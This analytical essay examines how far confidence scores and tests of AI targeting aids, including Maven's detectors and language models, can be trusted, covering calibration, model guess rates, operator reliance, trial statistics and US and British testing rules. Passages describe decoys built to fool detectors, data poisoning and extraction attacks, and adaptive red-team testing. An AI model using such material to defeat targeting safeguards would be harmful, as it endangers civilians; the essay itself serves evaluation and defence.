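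The evidence on ensembles, which average the outputs of several models, is divided. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a large 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues in which ensembles stayed calibrated as conditions changed. Lehmann and colleagues found that theirs did not. The likely reason is that its five members shared one fixed image model and differed only in the last layer, so all five missed whatever the shared part missed. An ensemble of separately trained models might work better, and one of different sensors better still. An alternative, a classifier based on Gaussian processes, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, so it makes sense only for a force that expects a lot of cloud.

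*Explicit Abstention Knobs* also separates two kinds of change in an image. In the first, the image looks different but still contains the answer, as when snow covers the ground around a tank, and better training can help. In the second, the evidence is gone, as when smoke hides the vehicle. Correcting the confidence scores cannot restore it, so the only right output is low confidence or none.

Deception is worse than bad weather because the enemy builds decoys to earn high scores. Suppose a conformal system covers 90 per cent of ordinary objects, but a fifth of the objects it classifies are decoys that fool it every time. Coverage falls to 72 per cent, and the operator's screen doesn't show the drop. Statisticians can restore the guarantee after some changes by giving more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new ones, but they need to know how the mix of objects has changed,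 which the enemy is trying to hide.

The most reliable remedy is to refit the correction on labelled images from the new place, season and sensor. Until someone does, the operator has no good reason to trust a displayed confidence of 0.9 under those conditions.

### Language models

Confidence is harder to interpret when the output is prose. Language models are now part of targeting software, including Maven. In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026), a US Air Force officer, expects them to help at nearly every stage of joint planning, from summarising intelligence to drafting orders. He suggests treating them as junior lieutenants who are capable but flawed and need constant evaluation.

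Comparing a language model to a lieutenant is helpful up to a point. A lieutenant who doesn't know the answer usually hesitates or is known to be unreliable, but a language model can state an invented unit designation as fluently as a real one. A lieutenant's habits also last, while a new version of a model may behave quite differently from the previous one. Perry's paper comparing models was accepted in May 2025 and published in March 2026, by which time its results described old products.

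#### Where the number comes from

A language model can supply at least three kinds of confidence estimate. The software can read the probability the model assigned to each word of its answer, but a low probability may only mean that the same fact could have been worded differently. It can ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, but they will also agree if the model makes the same mistake every time. Or it can ask the model to state how sure it is.

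The system generates its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its answer, and nothing forces that number to match the model's internal probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the two on degraded images. As its title indicates, the internal probabilities indicated errors that the stated confidence did not. The study covered only two small models, so it doesn't establish how the largest ones behave, but it gives buyers a reason to ask whether the screen displays stated confidence or internal probabilities.

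Verbal statements of confidence also need checking. US intelligence standards define "very likely" as 80 to 95 per cent, but a language model may use the phrase as most people do, without a specific range. A staff can test the phrase as it would test a detector's confidence score of 0.9, by collecting 200 of the model's statements that contain it and counting how many were true.

The wording of an explanation also affects how much readers trust an answer. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people who read a model's standard explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, readers judged the accuracy of the answers better.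 Developers can therefore partly address the problem by changing the wording.

#### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. The test began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind it, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of a model's responses, excluding correct ones, that were wrong answers rather than refusals or partial answers.

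Leading models vary widely. The figures below come from three Artificial Analysis sources: its late-October article on Gemini 4 Carbon, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, and its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Model and effort setting | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
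| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |

The two rows for Gemini 4 Carbon suggest that the rate can depend on a setting that an operator may never see.

A low guess rate does not by itself make a model's answers dependable. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79 per cent, and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it did not get right. Yet about 87 per cent of the answers it gave were right. A hypothetical model that knows 40 answers in 100 and guesses at 3 of the rest would have a guess rate of 5 per cent, and 93 per cent of its answers would be right, but it would leave the user without an answer 57 times. An operator reading a single answer needs to know what share of the model's answers are right, while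 a commander choosing a product also needs to know how often it will give one.

A test's scoring rule also affects which behaviour looks best. If only right answers count, a model does best by always guessing. The net score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 0.5. If a strike requires 95 per cent confidence, a wrong answer would have to lose 19 points for guessing to raise the expected score only above that level.

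Guess rates change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had dropped from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was later 59 per cent, but the firm had replaced some of the questions in October, so the rise doesn't show that the newer model guesses more. The test measures recall of general knowledge, whereas a targeting staff will mostly ask about documents it has supplied. A force would therefore have to measure the guess rate on its own material and repeat the measurement whenever the supplier changes the model.

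### Do confidence displays improve decisions?

Even a well-calibrated confidence estimate is useful only if seeing it helps people make better decisions. Early experiments were encouraging. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave 24 people a simulated aid that queried a soldier's transponder. A reply identified the soldier as a friend, but if there was no reply, the aid gave the feedback "unknown", which could mean an enemy or a friend whose transponder had failed. The experimenters varied the reliability of this feedback and told half the participants how reliable it was.

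Participants who knew how reliable the aid was adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately as its reliability changed. Reliance on the aid's feedback correlated with trust in it but not with beliefs about its reliability, so a stated figure may have to change how much people trust an aid before it changes what they do. However, the experimenters gave participants a true figure, while soldiers would get one from a developer who had measured it elsewhere.

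McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a decision aid for aircraft icing with 30 instructor pilots. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw its confidence updated from moment to moment. Those who saw the updates had fewer icing-related stalls and more often reversed their first response when it wasn't working. The updates probably helped because the pilots could act on a low confidence reading.

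Operators' reliance can also depend on which statistic they see. In a simulated surveillance task with 60 people, those who saw the probability that a threat detector's alert was right, or the detector's overall success rate, relied on it more appropriately than those who saw how many threats it caught and how many harmless objects it did not flag. The arithmetic of base rates would suggest this, because people given the last two figures have to work out for themselves how likely an alert is to be right.

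Later results are less favourable. In one experiment, showing confidence information for each case made people accept less advice when confidence was low. They rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, so there was no net effect on accuracy. Showing the reasoning behind the advice did improve accuracy. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested feedback designed to calibrate people's trust. The feedback did not help people use the automation more accurately, and it added nothing to the benefit of a more transparent display.

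In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), people who saw a model's confidence followed the model more when the number was high, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. In the face-matching test, airport officers' trust also rose on one questionnaire without a significant gain in accuracy. Across the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions of all kinds improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

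The 500 detections show how a display can increase reliance without changing accuracy. Suppose an analyst working alone would correctly identify 75 per cent of the 200 objects marked 0.9. If the display persuades him to accept every label, his accuracy stays the same, because 75 per cent of the labels are correct. To do better, he needs evidence that the detector lacks and time to examine it.

The same display can lead the operator to check the wrong objects. If he has time to examine 100, the stated confidence gives him reason to choose the group marked 0.6, where he would find about 40 errors, but nobody was going to strike those objects. If he examined 100 objects marked 0.9 instead, he would find about 25 errors before a strike, compared with the 10 he would expect from the display.

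People may also rely on a system most when its confidence is least reliable. In an experiment on target-recognition aids for soldiers, participants relied on the aid more when targets were far away and hard to see, but the detector also gets a poor image in those conditions. Instead of a bare probability, a display for such cases could show a track record, such as "150 of the last 200 detections marked 0.9 in fog were right". Designers would still have to test whether operators use the record well, and someone would have to check which past detections had been right.

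## What testing shows that a system is dependable enough for a mission?

A track record takes months to build, so a force has to rely on tests before a system's first mission. Operators respond to the word "tested" even when it means little. The West Point cadets changed more of their answers when told that an adviser was well tested, although it was no more accurate than the other adviser.

Verification shows that a system meets its written requirements, and validation shows that it meets its users' needs. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), describes the difference as building the thing right and building the right thing. Suppose a detector must label 95 per cent of vehicles correctly in daylight video. A developer can verify that in a laboratory, but the detector will fail validation if the brigade that receives it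 fights mostly at night. In operational testing, the kind of people who will use the system try it in realistic conditions, with their usual equipment and workload. This is the most direct form of validation and usually the slowest.

Machine-learning engineers use "validation" in another sense, which can mislead buyers. In the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, a validation dataset is a set of examples that developers use to tune a model. A vendor who reports 97 per cent accuracy on validation data has not shown that the system meets users' needs. The figure probably also overstates the model's accuracy, because the developers tuned the model to raise it.

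### Stating the task, the tolerable error and the conditions

A test needs a claim that the results could prove false. For example, the claim might be that analysts who use a launcher detector on daylight video from a particular drone will label fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as launchers and miss fewer than 1 in 20 launchers. "The system supports targeting" is too vague to test. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes organising all the evidence about a US military system, from the origin of its training data to its security tests, around explicit claims. It also proposes keeping that evidence current while the system is in service.

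The example has separate limits for false positives and false negatives because they do different amounts of harm. One way to set these limits is to compare the system with what it replaces. The Ministry of Defence accepts an argument that an AI's risk is no greater than that of the human decisions it replaces. This is a sensible minimum, but the force can apply it only if it has already measured how often its people were wrong. Even with the same error rate, a system that makes decisions ten times as fast will make ten times as many errors in the same period.

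The claim must also state the conditions of use, which engineers call the operational design domain. For a detector, these include the terrain, weather, sensor, altitude and likely enemy behaviour. British testers have to cover the whole domain, including its edges, and show that the system behaves safely when an input falls outside it. Konaev and colleagues illustrate the danger of omitting awkward cases from tests with the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that it had recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations. It was much worse at recognising people who behaved unexpectedly, for instance by crossing outside a crosswalk or walking beside a bicycle.

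### Testing on unseen data

A model can score well on familiar examples by memorising them. The US manual therefore requires a test set that shares no examples with the developers' data and that testers keep from the developers. It must resemble real operations, include conditions new to the model, and allow for erroneous inputs. In Britain, a separate team uses its own data to verify the model. According to the European Defence Agency's *Toolkits and Frameworks*, developers typically fall short of this, training and testing models on only a few curated datasets.

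Testers should hold back whole flights, places and seasons from training rather than split one collection of images at random. A drone's camera records many nearly identical frames each second, so a random split puts near-copies of the training images in the test set. If a developer trains on every other frame and tests on the rest, for example, the test contains new files but the same vehicles in the same light.

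Artificial images can fill some of the gaps, and both countries allow them. The Ministry of Defence warns that an AI may respond to features of an image that a person would not use. A simulated launcher that looks real to an analyst may therefore be a poor test of a detector. Testers should report results on real and artificial images separately.

### How many clean trials are enough?

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean run, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5 per cent:

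(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A system whose failure rate is at the limit would pass by luck one time in 20.

| Failure rate to show, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | About 30 | About 46 |
| Below 1% | About 300 | About 470 |
| Below 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |

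Even 3,000 trials without an error would not rule out an error rate of 0.1 per cent, which would have meant about 13 wrong targets in the early weeks of the war with Iran.

A test that requires 300 trials without a failure will often reject good systems. A detector that fails once in 200 trials has half the failure rate that a 1 per cent limit allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of passing. To pass about three times in four, it would have to fail only once in 1,000 trials. Buyers can allow for this by planning a longer test that permits a failure or two. They have to set the number of permitted failures beforehand, because a tester who later dismisses a failure as bad luck or operator error can turn almost any result into a pass.

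Passing a test is also weaker evidence when a developer has made several attempts. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 test cases without a failure. If a developer submits ten such versions that fail on different examples, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. This is another reason to keep the test data from developers and to replace it after use.

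Only objects that are actually targets can be used to test whether a system misses too many targets. If 2 per cent of objects are targets, a tester who samples at random needs about 15,000 objects to get 300 targets, and must know what each object really is. Adding extra targets to the test saves time, but it makes the share of correct alerts higher than it would be in the field.

### Correlated trials and rare conditions

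Three hundred trials without a failure are much weaker evidence if the trials resemble one another. Suppose they come from ten flights, with 30 vehicles in each, and that haze or a dirty lens would make the detector fail for a whole flight. The test then amounts to about ten independent trials, and the upper bound on the share of bad flights is 26 per cent. Similarly, a tester who asks a language model ten questions 30 times each learns how consistently it answers those questions, but little about how it would answer others.

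A system can have a low average failure rate and still fail often in rare conditions. If 2 per cent of missions take place in fog, a random sample of 300 will include about six foggy ones. Six trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate in fog of up to 39 per cent. A detector that failed that often in fog and never in clear weather would have an overall failure rate of about 0.8 per cent, which would meet a 1 per cent limit. If the brigade then moved to a valley with fog on 30 per cent of missions, the overall rate would rise to about 12 per cent.

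Testers can deal with this by making a separate claim for fog and running 300 trials in it, but the number of trials soon multiplies. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain and three sensors make 60 combinations, which would need 18,000 clean trials. No force is likely to run that many for every system. The US manual lets testers set the amount of testing according to risk, so they can concentrate on the combinations in which a failure would do the most harm.

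A perfect test record is also a reason for some suspicion. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from Britain's defence research laboratory, advises that testers who find no negative evidence probably haven't looked hard enough. This advice is compatible with a rule that rewards clean runs, because the two apply to different kinds of testing. Testers use random trials to estimate how often a system fails, and they search deliberately for weak points to learn how it fails. Failures found in that search don't belong in the estimated rate, and a random sample without failures is no reason to stop searching.

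### Testing the operator and the system together

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system's performance may not correspond directly to how it performs in operations (CNAS (2025)). One reason is that the software changes what people do. The figures below are invented and describe a test in which one group of analysts labels 1,000 vehicles without software and a comparable group labels the same vehicles with it.

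| Result | Analysts alone | Software alone | Analysts with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, of all 1,000 vehicles | 880 | 900 | 910 |
| Right, of the 900 that the software labels correctly | 820 | 900 | 895 |
| Right, of the 100 that it labels wrongly | 60 | 0 | 15 |
| Ambulances and buses labelled as launchers | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Average time per vehicle | 60 seconds | – | 15 seconds |

The analysts with software have the highest accuracy and work four times as fast as those without it. But when the software is wrong, they get only 15 labels right, while analysts working alone get 60. They also make three times as many mistakes that could kill civilians. If one of those mistakes is more than six times as bad as any other error, the force is better off without the software, at least until it changes how analysts use it.

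Testers should set several pass criteria before they see any results. Operators using the system should be at least as accurate as people working alone, and should make severe errors no more often. They should also catch a specified share of the system's wrong outputs, and have enough time to check outputs at the pace of a real operation. A staff that will have 72 seconds for each decision learns little from a test with unlimited time.

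Perry scores language models on character, competence and control, then combines the scores into a weighted total. This total is useful for comparing products, but using it as a pass mark would be risky because a high score for one quality could offset a dangerous weakness in another.

The better the software, the harder it is to test how people handle its errors. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, 1,000 ordinary cases contain only about ten errors. An operator who catches eight of the ten might have a true catch rate anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. Testers therefore need to add known failures, as well as surprising but correct outputs like those in a reliance drill.

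Under the US manual, testers must assess whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. They must also evaluate the instructions users receive. These are the right things to examine, but a programme could satisfy the manual with a weak test of each, because the manual sets no minimum number of operators or errors that a test must include.

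### Testing under jamming and deception

Testers should next repeat the trials with late data, lost messages, false positions and decoys. US survivability and lethality tests must include attempts to corrupt a model's training data, fool the model with misleading inputs, and extract information from it. Testers can use simulation for conditions too dangerous or rare to create on a range, but someone has to check that the simulated faults resemble real ones.

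These trials measure more than accuracy. If testers cut the link to a no-strike list, the right response may be to hold fire. In that case, a team that notices the loss and stops passes, while one that carries on fails even if it happens to choose a lawful target. The scoring rules must state this in advance, or the team that carried on will look more effective.

Some of the attackers in the test should know how the system works and be free to change their methods as they learn. Even if they fail 300 times, the 3/*n* rule gives no bound on the success of future attacks, because attackers choose their methods rather than drawing them at random. The result shows that these attackers did not find a way in with the time and information they had.

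### Monitoring and retesting

A test result describes one version of a system under one set of conditions. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use because the data change, enemies adapt or the force uses it somewhere new. US programmes must therefore have a monitoring plan with criteria for further testing. Testers must help detect changes in the data promptly and help ensure that the system can be returned to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem. British users must monitor the system's performance and check whether conditions still match those in which it passed.

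Monitoring takes time to detect a problem. Suppose a detector normally gives a wrong label 1 per cent of the time, and a unit checks 20 randomly chosen labels a day. The unit suspends the detector if it finds four or more errors in the 100 labels checked over five days. If the detector were working normally, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 2 per cent of five-day periods. If the error rate rose to 5 per cent, the unit would have about a 74 per cent chance of noticing in the first five days. At 1,000 labels a day, the detector would have produced about 250 wrong labels in those five days. Checking more labels each day would shorten the delay but take more people.

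The checks also need evidence beyond what the system used, such as a newer image. Checking labels will not reveal targets that the system missed.

#### After an update

An update may improve a system's overall accuracy but make it worse at an important task. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 40 of them of ambulances. The old version gets 920 images right, including 36 of the ambulances, while the new version gets 940 right but only 24 of the ambulances. Engineers call this loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting. To guard against it, the Ministry of Defence requires tests of both old and new behaviour after each update.

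After an update, testers can save effort by running the old and new versions on the same recorded cases. If the labels differ on 100 of 3,000 cases, people need to study only those 100 to find what the update changed. But this comparison doesn't test how the system performs in new conditions or how operators will react to the change. Once developers have used a failed case to correct the model, testers can still use it to check that the fault has not returned, but it is no longer unseen data.

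### What US, British and NATO rules require

The US manual and JSP 936 appeared within a few weeks of each other in late 2024.

| | United States: Manual 5000.101 | United Kingdom: JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI acquired for defence, with a focus on models trained on labelled examples | All defence projects that include AI |
| Generative AI, such as language models | Excluded until test methods mature | Included |
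| Test data | Independent set that developers never see | Separate set for an independent verification team |
| Operators | Tests of accuracy, workload and response to unexpected behaviour | Users take part in design and testing, including after retraining |
| Hostile action | Attacks on the data and the model | Analysis of how enemies could interfere |
| In service | Plan for monitoring and further tests | Monitoring at an "appropriate rate" and tests after updates |

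Both leave each programme to set its own tolerable error rate. The largest gap in the US manual is that it excludes generative AI, so it covers Maven's object detectors in principle but not a language model that ranks targets.

The British rules in JSP 936 are broader, but the Ministry of Defence calls them an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A team that cannot yet comply must understand the risk and plan how it will comply. The ministry must not adopt the AI if too much uncertainty remains after testing. JSP 936 also requires training that helps users match their trust to the system's performance under different conditions. Few testing rules address this so directly.

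Britain says its principles for responsible use of AI are closely aligned with NATO's. In November 2024, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was still developing a certification standard. Without a common standard, each country has to decide how far to accept an ally's tests. Before British forces use foreign AI, a responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets UK policy, even if the United States has already approved it.

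Another US rule, Directive 3000.09, governs autonomy in weapon systems, but software that leaves the decision to a person does not fit easily into that category. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the government should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The argument is persuasive for testing, since a wrong target can cause the same harm whether or not a person approves it.

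### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing across the US armed forces to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cuts as removing redundant work that did not help deliver the best systems quickly. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. The services still run their own tests.

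A later audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found more serious effects. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

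The audit covers all kinds of weapons and does not show that any AI system was tested less well. But the same office wrote the manual on testing AI, and that manual still has to be extended to language models.

#### Faster adoption of commercial models

In January 2026, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) set a goal of deploying the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). Its strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Secretary Pete Hegseth described such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

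There is a reasonable case for deploying new models quickly, because an old model may make more mistakes than its replacement, and delay harms soldiers too. Field use can also produce good evidence if someone records the errors. However, the strategy calls for measures of usage, mission impact and speed of deployment, and operators may use a system heavily even when they are often relying on its mistakes.

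Thirty days is enough for some tests. Software can process 3,000 recorded images quickly. If a trial with operators takes ten minutes, 300 trials take 50 hours, or about six working days for one team. But 3,000 trials take 500 hours, so a force would need three teams working in parallel to finish in a month. A force with a deadline is therefore most likely to cut tests with people, although those are the tests that show whether anyone catches the software's errors.

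By May 2026, the department had agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Having several suppliers reduces dependence on any one of them but creates more combinations of model and software to test. techUK, a British industry body, argues in *The UK’s defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* that in the February dispute with Anthropic, the US military had no independent way to evaluate the company's model and so no shared basis for settling whether it was reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

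#### New duties to test

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, also requires agencies to test and validate the AI they adopt. Officials had 120 days to submit standard test methods for review and 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Contracts or other measures must ensure that no company can disable a system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects the value of earlier tests, which an undisclosed update could make irrelevant. However, approving a change does not mean retesting the system, and the memorandum also directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay".

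Congress set a slower schedule. Its *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) required a new team to write, by June 2027, a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. The Secretary of Defense must then assess all major systems by January 2028. Major systems include those with at least 500 users a year whose failure or compromise could do serious harm, so Maven very probably qualifies. A supplier that released a model every three months would release eight between the January 2026 strategy and the deadline for the first assessments.

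The law puts the department's chief AI officer in charge of the team that writes the framework. Under the January strategy, that same officer must deliver new models within 30 days and remove obstacles to their use. The law does not guarantee the operational testing office a seat on the team, although the secretary can add one. An independent tester would have less reason to write a standard that lets new models through easily. The House Armed Services Committee has since proposed a framework for deploying models rapidly and a programme for reporting AI incidents, which would help with monitoring.

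### What do Maven's published figures show?

The best-known figure for Maven's performance comes from Probasco's study of the 18th Airborne Corps, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. The comparison shows a large gain in output per person, even if contractors and distant analysts now do some of the work that the earlier cell did itself, but it does not show how many of the targets were correct.

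If each cell handled 1,000 targets a day and got 2 per cent wrong, both would produce 20 wrong targets a day, but the older cell would have 100 people for each wrong target and the newer cell would have one. The staffing figures don't show whether the software makes fewer errors than the 1,980 people it replaced or removes the people who would have noticed the errors.

Other published figures, such as the corps' goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, also concern speed. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, describes its pace in the war with Iran as inconceivable five years earlier. If a faster system halves the error rate but produces ten times as many targets, it produces five times as many wrong ones.

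Early Maven models were less than 30 per cent accurate in new terrain, according to Manson's book. Those figures are years old, so they don't indicate how well Maven performs now, but they show that a programme can expand while its detectors perform poorly in unfamiliar places.

A fair comparison would test the old and new methods on the same recorded cases, with known answers. Testers would count wrong targets, missed targets and protected sites mistaken for targets, and record how long people spent checking. They would also include cases like Minab, where the image is clear but the database is wrong. The Pentagon could publish the error rates without revealing the specific weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

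### Can any test anticipate an adapting enemy?

Critics of testing can argue that these calculations assume the future will resemble the past, while an enemy tries to make it different. An enemy who learns that a certain net hides a launcher will put the same net on all his launchers. A failure that happened once in 1,000 trials on the range could then happen every time. More trials would not have helped unless one of them had included that net.

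A decoy that fools a model can fool it in every unit that runs the same version, whereas analysts may not all be fooled by the same decoy. An enemy therefore gains more from studying a widely used model, and the force loses more before it can react. This vulnerability does not by itself rule out using a model, since armies still use analysts, radar and maps, which are also fallible.

This is a strong argument against approving a system for "targeting" in general, but a weaker one against approving it for a stated task, in conditions that testers have covered, with continued monitoring. Automated air defences work on a similar principle. Summers notes that they can complete an engagement without human intervention, but only within narrow parameters that people set beforehand. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado shows how this approach can fail when the parameters are too broad.

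An enemy can still deceive a system within the limits set on its use, but those limits reduce the harm he can do before someone notices. A detector that only tells analysts where to look may waste their time when a decoy fools it, while one that nominates targets can lead to a wrongful strike. The first use can reasonably begin with less evidence, and its record can help determine whether to allow the second.

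Limiting a system to the conditions it was tested in works only if someone enforces the limits. A unit under pressure will be tempted to use a detector tested in daylight at dusk, then at night, especially if nothing goes wrong the first few times. An officer outside the targeting staff should have the authority to suspend the system when conditions leave the tested range or when random checks find too many errors. The staff also needs to have practised working without the system, or the officer may hesitate to suspend it during a battle.
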